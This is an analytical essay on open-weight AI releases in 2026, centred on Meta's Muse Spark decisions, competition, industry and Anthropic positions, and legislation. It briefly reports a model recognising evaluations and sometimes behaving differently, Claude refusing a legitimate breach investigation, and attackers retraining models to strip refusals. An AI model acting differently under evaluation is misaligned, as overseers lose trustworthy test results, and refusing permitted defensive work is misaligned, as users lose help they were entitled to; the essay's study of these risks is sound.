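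But both companies are leaders with closed models, so their cases are weaker evidence about trailing developers. Anthropic could wait six weeks without much danger of an open model catching up, since the best one was about three months behind. Its closed rivals were the greater threat. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back a model that misbehaved, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Customers have no similar reason to want resistance to malicious fine-tuning, which matters more in an open release. The closest case among trailing developers is Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3.

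OpenAI may fairly soon have to decide what to do about an open model as dangerous as its own, a decision that neither it nor Anthropic has faced so far. In September 2026 the company rated Astra as its first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity and, in *Path to Astra*, announced stronger safeguards for its release. If open models remain six to seven months behind in computer security, one could match Astra in March or April 2027. OpenAI's safeguards would then inconvenience its customers but do less to stop attackers, who could download the open model instead. The company would have a commercial reason to relax the safeguards, and the competitor clause, if still in force, might allow it to.

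## Meta's reversals in 2026

In April 2026 Meta kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed, partly for safety reasons. In October it published the weights of a later version. These decisions bear on whether a company that is behind gains by opening its models, and whether competition makes it less careful in releasing them.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023 and went on to build a family of open-weight models. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that because Meta didn't depend on selling access to models, releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*). Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Llama gave it influence over what other developers built, while rivals earned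 more by selling access, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Llama 4, released in April 2025, did poorly on independent tests, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company's own results "were fudged a little bit", according to Williams (2026) in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. The next month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

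Meta was behind after Llama 4, yet it released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026, so being behind is not enough to make a company open its models. Muse Spark was not at the frontier either. Wang acknowledged that it trailed in coding, and Meta employees who tried it for software work still preferred Anthropic's Claude, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. Meta had built Muse Spark mainly for its own apps, so publishing the weights would have lost it few sales of access.

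Lost revenue is therefore a poor explanation for the April decision, unless Meta was already thinking about later sales. In July it started offering the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, to outside developers through an API. Wang gave the other obvious explanation, that the model was too risky to open.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Meta releases Muse Spark, closed |
| 28 April | Date on Meta's safety report for Muse Spark |
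| July | Meta offers Muse Spark 1.1 through an API |
| 17 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |
| 10 August | Meta opens Muse Glimmer and promises to open Muse Spark 1.2 |
| 2 September | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.3, closed |
| 12 October | Meta releases Muse Wonder, closed |
| 15 October | Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open |

### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

In its safety report, Meta concluded that Muse Spark was likely "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Under the company's framework, a model is high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several threat scenarios, such as a small, low-skilled group carrying out complex laboratory work. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark would contribute in this way, and it treated that doubt as a reason for the higher rating, even though it hadn't shown that the model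 would.

Meta then added three kinds of safeguards. The model refused dangerous requests, other systems detected and deterred people who kept trying, and Meta monitored suspicious behaviour over longer periods. Meta judged that these measures reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and approved Muse Spark for its assistant, Meta AI. In a report dated 3 June, Meta (2026) found the same safeguards adequate for releasing a related version, Muse Spark Contemplating, within Meta AI.

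Refusals are the only safeguard that would come with a downloaded copy of Muse Spark. Meta measured them on the finished product, which refused 98.0% of requests on BioTIER, a test of questions that could help someone make biological weapons. The model alone might have refused fewer.

Some of Muse Spark's weaknesses mattered less because the model was closed. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model with access to software tools will carry out harmful tasks, Muse Spark complied 26.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta treated this as a baseline for future products, since most of the attacks it had in mind required users to connect outside tools. Users couldn't yet do that in Meta AI, whereas someone who downloads a model can connect any tools they like.

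Wang gave a shorter version of this reasoning in late spring, when he told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high-risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology. Mint reports that he argued Meta could apply guardrails in its own products that would not exist once the weights were public. He also said Meta would keep publishing models that it judged "fit and safe" to release.

Meta could have argued that the marginal risk of opening Muse Spark was small because attackers already had something about as good. An open model had matched or beaten Muse Spark on two of the safety report's three tests of practical obstacles, and Muse Spark led only on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. Meta kept the model closed anyway, which is some evidence that it took the rating seriously.

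### The return to open weights

Meta had never given up on open models. On the day it launched Muse Spark, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Kimi K3 came out more than three months later, so it can't have given Meta the idea.

The first of these models was Muse Glimmer, which Meta published on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Meta trained it by distillation, using the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Opening Glimmer is consistent with Wang's position, because a distilled model can be much less capable than the original.

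Meta also promised that day to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This was harder to reconcile with what Wang had said than Meta's other announcement. Nolan described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market, so Meta was promising to open its best model, as Moonshot had just done.

Zuckerberg defended the policy in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that powerful AI is safest when many people have it, because people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check. He wrote that someone with sole access to an AI superb at hacking could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to repair their systems. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also wanted American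 open models to be the best in the world, and warned that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

The hacking example works only if repairs reach users before attackers strike, and it applies poorly to biology, which Zuckerberg treated separately. He wrote that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious problems, and he admitted that there was little precedent. He proposed controlling dangerous materials rather than knowledge, speeding up the development of treatments, and changing strategy if harmful examples began to appear, though a change in strategy would come too late for any model Meta had already released openly.

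Muse Spark Open came out 66 days after the promise, and by then Meta had two newer releases. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without saying whether it would open the weights. Three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that these models are closed and that Meta sells the best versions to businesses, competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI.

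Zuckerberg's claim to have reached the frontier was roughly right. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full 56 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both on 53, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. The basic Muse Wonder scored 52. Meta charged $20 per million output tokens for the basic model, the same as Anthropic's price for Opus 5.5, and offered Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding product.

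In October Meta behaved like the other leaders, selling its best model and giving away an older one. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says Wang told of Meta generally not opening its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The commercial case for opening Llama also no longer fully applied, because Meta now sells access to models. Opening Muse Wonder would cost it some of those sales, though they are probably still small compared with its advertising revenue.

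This fits premise 1 better than the April decision does, but it doesn't show whether Meta's motives were commercial or about safety. A company's most capable model is usually the one that would earn the most and could do the most damage, so either concern would have led Meta to keep Muse Wonder closed and open Muse Spark instead.

### What Meta says it changed

In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. It also says it tested the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement refers readers to the model card for scores and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

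Additional safety training helps mainly against casual misuse, and Meta doesn't claim in the announcement that the new refusals would survive retraining. The company encourages developers to train the model further and recommends software for doing so. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published the same day, describes support for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples, and reinforcement learning. Attackers can use these tools too, though most people will use them for ordinary purposes.

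Meta's release criteria might give more protection. In the April version of its framework, Meta says that when it tests an open model's safeguards, it will consider attackers who can retrain the model. Meta can release a model rated high risk only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Together, these rules are demanding, because a model that is dangerous without its safeguards is still dangerous if an attacker can remove them, however often the original version refuses requests.

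Muse Spark Open could have passed such a test in three ways:

- it was less dangerous than the April model even without safeguards
- its safeguards were unusually hard to remove
- better tests had ruled out the danger that Meta couldn't rule out in April

Meta may also have changed the test itself. The October announcement refers to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, whereas the April document is called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The criteria may be the same under both names, but we can't assume that Meta applied the April ones.

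The April framework also says, as an example of acceptable scores on BioTIER, that a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time normally and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks designed to get past its refusals. If a model scored just 40% under attack and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time. Meta might notice repeated attempts in its own app, but not on a private computer. Meta says it may require higher scores where the type of release increases the risk, and it would need to do so for an open model.

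The people who decide on releases may have changed as well. In April the framework let either Wang, as chief AI officer, or the director of alignment and risk approve a model. In August Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. That gives some power to people who don't build the models. But Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which limits how independent the board can be. Meta's October announcement also doesn't mention a board review.

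The model was also different from the one Meta had assessed in April, though not obviously safer. It was two updates newer, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* had already reported better performance in a variety of areas after the first update. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as a model for coding and long tasks. In April it had rated Muse Spark's hacking risk as moderate or lower partly because the model was well behind its peers, solving 65.4% of the challenges on a test called Cybench at the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A later model built for coding may have closed some of that gap.

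More people can run Muse Spark Open than Kimi K3. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta says two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory can hold it. K3 needs at least eight data-centre chips. Retraining a model of this size still takes far more computing power than running it, but only one person has to retrain it and share the result. Muse Spark Open could therefore add to the risk from people who couldn't run K3, even if K3 is more capable.

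In the April framework, Meta promised to update a model's safety report promptly if the model went from closed to open. By early December, 51 days after the release, a brief search found no full report on Muse Spark Open, though Meta may have published one without attracting attention. The model card is a partial substitute, but to replace a full report it would need to include results from copies that Meta deliberately trained to be dangerous, as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did.

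### Three explanations

Meta may have opened Muse Spark because of pressure from competitors, because its safeguards had improved, or because the version it released was less dangerous. More than one of these could be true, since pressure could explain why Meta wanted to open a strong model and safer weights could explain why it felt able to. Premise 3 depends on whether pressure led Meta to accept a risk that a safety-minded developer would have refused. The table shows what we should expect to find if each explanation were the main reason for the change since April.

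| Explanation | Danger once an attacker has retrained the model | Other evidence we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure lowered the standard | At least as high as Muse Spark's in April | Looser criteria, or internal documents that justify the release by rivals' models |
| Better safeguards | High only after long and costly retraining | A method whose durability outsiders have tested |
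| A less risky version | Low even without safeguards | Lower scores than Muse Spark on the same biology tests |

Meta had competitive reasons to open a model. In one section of his essay, Zuckerberg argues that the United States has to stay ahead of foreign rivals in both open and closed models. Nolan suggests that Meta may also have wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), a news agency report in Khaleej Times, adds that flexible American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over its closed rivals. Meta also advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, a position it lost to Amazon's Ergo less than seven weeks later. None of this shows that Meta lowered its safety standard to release the model.

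The timing doesn't show it either. Meta made its promise 24 days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, but Thinking Machines had released Inkling in July and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Strong open models were coming out so often that almost any date that summer would have been close to a rival's release. K3 may still have affected which model Meta chose to open, or how soon. To find out, we would need to know Meta's plans before 17 July and whether they changed afterwards.

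The wait of more than nine weeks between promise and release doesn't settle the matter either. Meta may have spent the time on safety training and tests, which would suggest that it wasn't in much of a hurry. It may also have needed the time for engineering, or wanted Muse Wonder on sale before it gave away Muse Spark.

Better refusal scores alone would be weak evidence for the new safeguards, because they wouldn't answer Wang's objection that Meta's guardrails wouldn't exist outside its own products. Muse Spark was already very good at refusing dangerous biology requests in April, scoring 98.0% on BioTIER, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4, yet Wang still regarded public weights as a problem. Meta would have to show that the new safeguards withstand attempts to remove them. Outsiders can check this because they have the weights. They could retrain the model and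 record how much data, time and money it takes before it helps with dangerous tasks.

Tests of the model's ordinary behaviour would be less convincing. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had tested before. Meta investigated and found that this recognition had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous abilities. That is fairly reassuring about the April ratings, but later versions may behave differently.

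The third explanation fits Muse Glimmer well and Muse Spark Open less well. Meta didn't mention removing dangerous knowledge from the larger model, and newer versions usually know more. The best evidence would be scores for Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open on the same biology tests, without refusals and after equally thorough training in dangerous subjects. If the newer model did worse, Meta would have a good explanation for its reversal.

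Meta could also have learned that the original model was less dangerous than it feared. Its April rating reflected uncertainty, which Meta might have reduced with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model. In that case, the release could still be reasonable even if the model and the safeguards had changed little.

Meta's leaders may instead have looked at similar evidence and accepted more risk. In spring Wang emphasised the warning signs in biology, while in August Zuckerberg emphasised how rarely anyone had caused such harm. These statements are compatible, so they don't prove that Meta had become more tolerant of risk. Even if it had, that wouldn't prove competition was the cause, because Zuckerberg had argued for open models long before Kimi K3. But if the full report showed that a retrained Muse Spark Open was still high risk, Meta would have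 published a model that its April rules didn't allow, whatever its reasons.

Muse Spark 1.3 could provide a clearer test, because Meta hasn't committed to opening it. If Meta first published the results for retrained copies and opened the weights only if those copies passed, outsiders could compare its decision with its own criteria. If it opened the weights first and again promised the report for later, outsiders would have to guess its motives, as they did in October.

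## Whether pressure to open is harmful, and what rules would change it

Competition may have led Meta and Moonshot to publish models sooner than they otherwise would have, but that doesn't mean it harmed the public. Premise 5 is that such competition leaves the public worse off than coordinated caution would. American AI companies argued over a similar claim in July and August 2026, after White House officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

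### The industry letter

On 24 July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and many others published an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend.

The signatories argue on economic grounds that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition then spreads beyond model developers to chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers prices. Customers can keep their data to themselves, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier.

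That summer, a disagreement between Anthropic and the White House over how serious a security vulnerability was led to export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Anyone running downloaded weights would have been able to keep working, which supports the point about dependence.

On safety, the signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. In their view, open models let many teams find and repair flaws, whereas closed ones can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also argue that if everybody relies on a few closed models, the failure of any one would affect everybody.

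Hardly anyone disputes the economic benefits, and they count in the safety-minded developer's favor. The weakest part of the letter is its preference for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That approach works for products the maker can recall, but open weights can't be recalled, so a rule adopted only after harm is demonstrated comes too late for the model that caused it.

### Amodei's reply

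Three days later Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thought a ban would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. One is an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States has and using it for conquest or repression. That government could train its model in secret, so it makes little difference which models American businesses download. The other is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models may well be riskier here, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so banning those businesses from using open models would not affect the attackers' copies.

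He proposed controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Only the testing proposal deals directly with release decisions. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would make trailing developers' models weaker, and so less dangerous to publish, but wouldn't reduce the developers' incentive to publish them. Chip controls might even increase that incentive, since a developer that lacks the chips to serve its own customers gains by letting others run its model.

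Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he wanted tests to settle such questions before release. The idea he rejected is slightly stronger than the letter's claim, since the signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

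### Keeping open models behind the frontier

By August 2025 OpenAI had published gpt-oss while keeping GPT-5 closed, and Meta had suggested it might do something similar. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against making this practice a policy. It argues that regulators should consider both the estimated harm and how confident anyone can be in that estimate. They should restrict a model only if the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it more cheaply elsewhere, for example by repairing software or controlling the ingredients of weapons. The essay also argues that if frontier AI becomes necessary for ordinary work, a permanent gap between open and closed models would leave everyone renting it from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism".

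The essay relies on a judgement that the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages. For hacking, that is now out of date. Kimi K3 has since completed an attack on a simulated network, and GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox fixes into working exploits. The essay's standard of proof is still reasonable, and there is now much more evidence about hacking to apply it to.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States and leave leadership in open models to other countries. The commentary compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice in the United States while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere.

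The commentary also cites the break-in at Hugging Face, where Claude refused much of the investigation because its safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 was about four to seven months behind the frontier in computer security, so the episode is good evidence that capable open models are useful but much weaker evidence that they need to be at the frontier. The same applies to the commentary's point that a rescue drone can't wait for a response from a distant data centre, because the model on a drone will usually be small.

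The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggested. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that governments could require outside evaluation before release, with the findings shared with a body such as CAISI. OpenAI, which signed the industry letter, asked Congress in September for mandatory evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should happen when a model does badly.

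### Who profits from each position

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who accused the closed developers of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting established companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that these developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the price, and Amodei himself acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

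Many of the signatories had as much to gain from the opposite policy. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that wider use of open models increases demand for Nvidia's chips and software. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that run open models. Meta promised to open its best model 17 days after the date on the letter. Google and OpenAI's decision to sign is harder to explain this way because they mainly sell closed models, but they gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

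None of this settles who is right. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that an open model is dangerous. A competitor that keeps its own models closed would call the model dangerous 95% of the time if it were, and 90% if it weren't. Its warning should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to about 51%. The warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it gives no reason to think the model is safe. Now suppose the model's own developer would warn of danger 30% of the time if the model were dangerous, and 5% if it weren't. A warning from the developer should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

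So a company's statements deserve more weight when they go against its own interests. Anthropic's opposition to a ban is a modest example, because the chip and distillation controls it prefers would also hold back its rivals. In Massachusetts, it supported a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. The stricter rules would have applied to Anthropic too, but it could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor could. Evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's sincerity is better still, such as tests in which outsiders retrain an open model and measure how dangerous it becomes.

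### Attack and defence

The signatories and Amodei disagree most directly over whether defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same model. Suppose both sides learn of a software flaw on the same day. The developer needs 10 days to write a fix, users need another 20 to install it, and attackers need 25 to build an attack, so users are exposed for 5 days. If both sides have a model that lets them write the fix and build the attack in one day each, the exposure grows to 20 days if installation still takes 20, but falls to 3 if users can install the fix in 3.

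In the example, attackers and defenders get the same help, and the outcome depends on how fast organisations install updates, which a better model may not change. Defenders do better if they can search their own software before attackers have the model, which is an argument for giving defenders early access rather than releasing the model to everyone at once. Anthropic gave defenders early access in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which provided its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work.

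The drawback of early access is that somebody has to choose who gets it. They would probably include a large bank but might overlook a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. Anyone can use open weights without asking for access, whereas Hugging Face found that even a paying customer of a closed model may be refused when they need help most. Giving defenders early access before an open release would address both concerns for some models, if the interval were long enough for fixes to reach users.

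In biology, Amodei fears, capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as the best case for such a defence. A hospital with a copy of the attacker's model would still have to wait for a vaccine. The industry letter's argument about defence is entirely about computer security, so its signatories could be right about that and Amodei right about biology. A rule could then place strict limits on models that can guide laboratory work and fairly loose ones on models that find software flaws.

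### Concentrated control

The signatories worry about a few companies controlling a technology everyone needs, and Brookings adds that such companies could capture their regulators. Amodei's greatest fear is also concentrated power, but in the hands of an authoritarian state. They disagree about which concentration of power is most dangerous and whether open weights do much to prevent it.

Open weights clearly help customers. A good open model three months behind the frontier limits what the leading companies can charge and gives people a fallback. Open weights probably do less to spread political or military power, because the strongest models may never leave the companies that trained them, and an organisation with a million chips can do far more with a public model than one with eight. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps only companies with other lucrative businesses will be willing to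 share frontier models, and maybe only for a time.

The government was able to take Fable and Mythos out of service. The public would have welcomed this if the models had been dangerous, but an abusive government could use the same power to cut off its critics. Tests of a model's abilities can't show how to weigh these possibilities. Someone who thinks a lasting monopoly on AI would be nearly as hard to undo as a leaked set of weights will accept more misuse to avoid a monopoly, and could reject premise 5 without making a factual mistake.

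### Restraint by one country

American restraint achieves less when the best open models are Chinese. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. If an American rule had blocked Ergo's release, attackers could still have downloaded a better model, so releasing Ergo probably added little risk unless it was much cheaper to run. Restraint is most effective when it applies to the developer that would otherwise be first to release a model with a new ability, and in late 2026 that was usually a Chinese company.

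Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks limited cooperation with China on the risk of biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries also proposed controls, which would require licences to export the weights and private technology of advanced models. The draft covers models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on any of several measures, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry cited the danger of attacks by non-state groups on critical infrastructure.

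The draft restricts open models much less than those thresholds suggest. Weights that are already public are exempt, and Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that exports involving open-source development could go ahead once the company had registered. If registration is the only requirement, the government would learn of a release without slowing it down. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive for companies to publish before the rule is final. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, eleven days before the consultation closed, but it may have planned that date anyway. Still, the proposal weakens the assumption that Beijing would never hold back a Chinese model.

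### Rules that would break the argument

**Equal testing before release** would make premise 3 false. In the earlier example, a developer expected to gain 30 by releasing its model untested and 22 by testing it first. A penalty of more than 8 for skipping the test would make testing the better choice. The developer would also lose less by waiting, since its rivals would have to wait too. For open models, the tests would have to include versions retrained to be dangerous, and a bad result would have to delay or stop the release.

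Testing closed models more strictly than open ones can make the pressure to open worse. If a government delayed each closed model by 30 days for testing but let open models through without delay, a 93-day capability lag would shrink by about a third, and trailing developers would have another reason to release their models openly.

**Liability** would make premise 2 false by making the developer pay for harm to others, but it is easy to impose too much of it. The table uses the earlier example of a trailing developer that gains 30 by opening its model, while outsiders receive benefits of 40.

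| Share of harm the developer pays | Its gain if harm is 60 | Its gain if harm is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | +30 |
| 40% | +6 | −6 |
| All | −30 | −60 |

As before, the release is worthwhile for the public only when the harm is 60. A developer that must pay for all the harm publishes in neither case, because it receives none of the outsiders' benefit. In this example, making it pay for any share of the harm between a third and a half leads it to the right decision in both cases. No court could work out that share for a real model, so a more practical rule might make developers pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. AI Frontiers objects that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for open models, and that closed developers' habits would probably define it. Victims would also have to find out which model an attacker used, and then collect from a developer that might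 be bankrupt or abroad.

**A fixed capability limit** would make premise 4 false, at least where companies justify a release by pointing to what rivals have already published, but only if the limit ignores rival models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the most advanced AI, ignores them in one provision but perhaps not in another. It doesn't count information as a catastrophic risk if people could get something similar from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company can't use a rival's AI to claim this exemption. But it also defines dangerous help with weapons as help that is "not publicly available", and a company might argue that a downloadable rival model makes such help public.

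**A set delay behind the frontier** would mainly weaken premise 1, because a trailing developer would win less attention for a model that was already old when it was opened. It would also remove the reward for publishing a week before a rival. Suppose developers could open a model only six months after a public closed model had reached the same level. On Raschka's figures, Moonshot would have had to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro until about 1 March 2027, while Amazon would have had to hold Ergo for only eight more days. The delay would give defenders time, but a model that can help build a biological weapon may be just as dangerous six months later. The rule would also give the leaders some control over when others could open their models, since the six months wouldn't start until a leader had released something comparable.

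**An agreement among developers or states** would also break premise 4, because no one would have to loosen its rules to keep up. In the model by Choi and colleagues, there are some cases where neither firm rushes if it trusts the other to wait. Four days after the industry letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, published a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The petition concerns AI research more than open release, but an agreement on release would in one way be easier to police, because a company can hide a training run but not the publication of weights. Once the weights are published, it is too late to do anything about that model, so the agreement would have to rely on penalties severe enough to deter the first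 breach. Companies that agreed among themselves on when to release products might also run into competition law, which is one reason to involve governments.

### The law in December 2026

No EU, California or US federal law bans open weights as such. The three jurisdictions differ on which developers must test their models or publish what they find.

In the EU, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation. A licence like Moonshot's may not qualify, because it sets separate terms for large resellers. The exemption also excludes models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test the models, including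 by trying to make them misbehave. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical incidents to the state, but they don't need its permission to release a model, open or closed.

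ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had passed 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that the largest was at roughly 2 × 10²⁵. The biggest Chinese open models are therefore large enough to fall under the EU's strictest duties but too small for California's law.

At the federal level, testing is voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to an advanced model before other trusted partners receive it. The section of the order that allows this cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that developers may not know in advance whether their model qualifies. It also expects voluntary rules like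 these to become a standard that companies feel they have to meet.

In August the White House defined its framework as covering only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials told companies that they were considering adding open models, Mitchell reports in *SCOOP* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That is fair about Chinese developers, but it doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models such as Ergo.

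Several bills would go further.

| Proposal | What it would do | What it means for open models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require risk reports above 10²⁶ operations, with audits and outside verification for larger developers | Releasing a model's weights can count as a major change that needs a new risk assessment |
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA 30 days, or 60 if extended, to review a model before release | A review could stop a dangerous release while that is still possible |
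| Anthropic's draft bill | Require testing and outside review, and let a federal judge halt a model | A court order would help only before publication |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar Chinese open models from government devices | It would reduce official use but not public availability |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the safety-minded standard, because it calls a risk acceptable only if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes a gap in the American AI Security Act, which would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

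Congress had passed none of these by the start of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author. The original would have stopped states from imposing similar duties, while the new version would override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

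### Who can afford the tests

Testing costs may unintentionally favour large firms. A full set of tests costing $5 million would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales and 5% of the revenue of one with $100 million. This objection is weaker for the developers that concerns about competition focus on. The trailing developer in the earlier revenue example gained $460 million by opening its model, so it could easily pay for the tests. The cost would matter more to a university or a non-profit like the Allen Institute.

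Rules can burden smaller firms in other ways. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models to the federal framework. A large company can afford to hire lawyers and former officials to find out.

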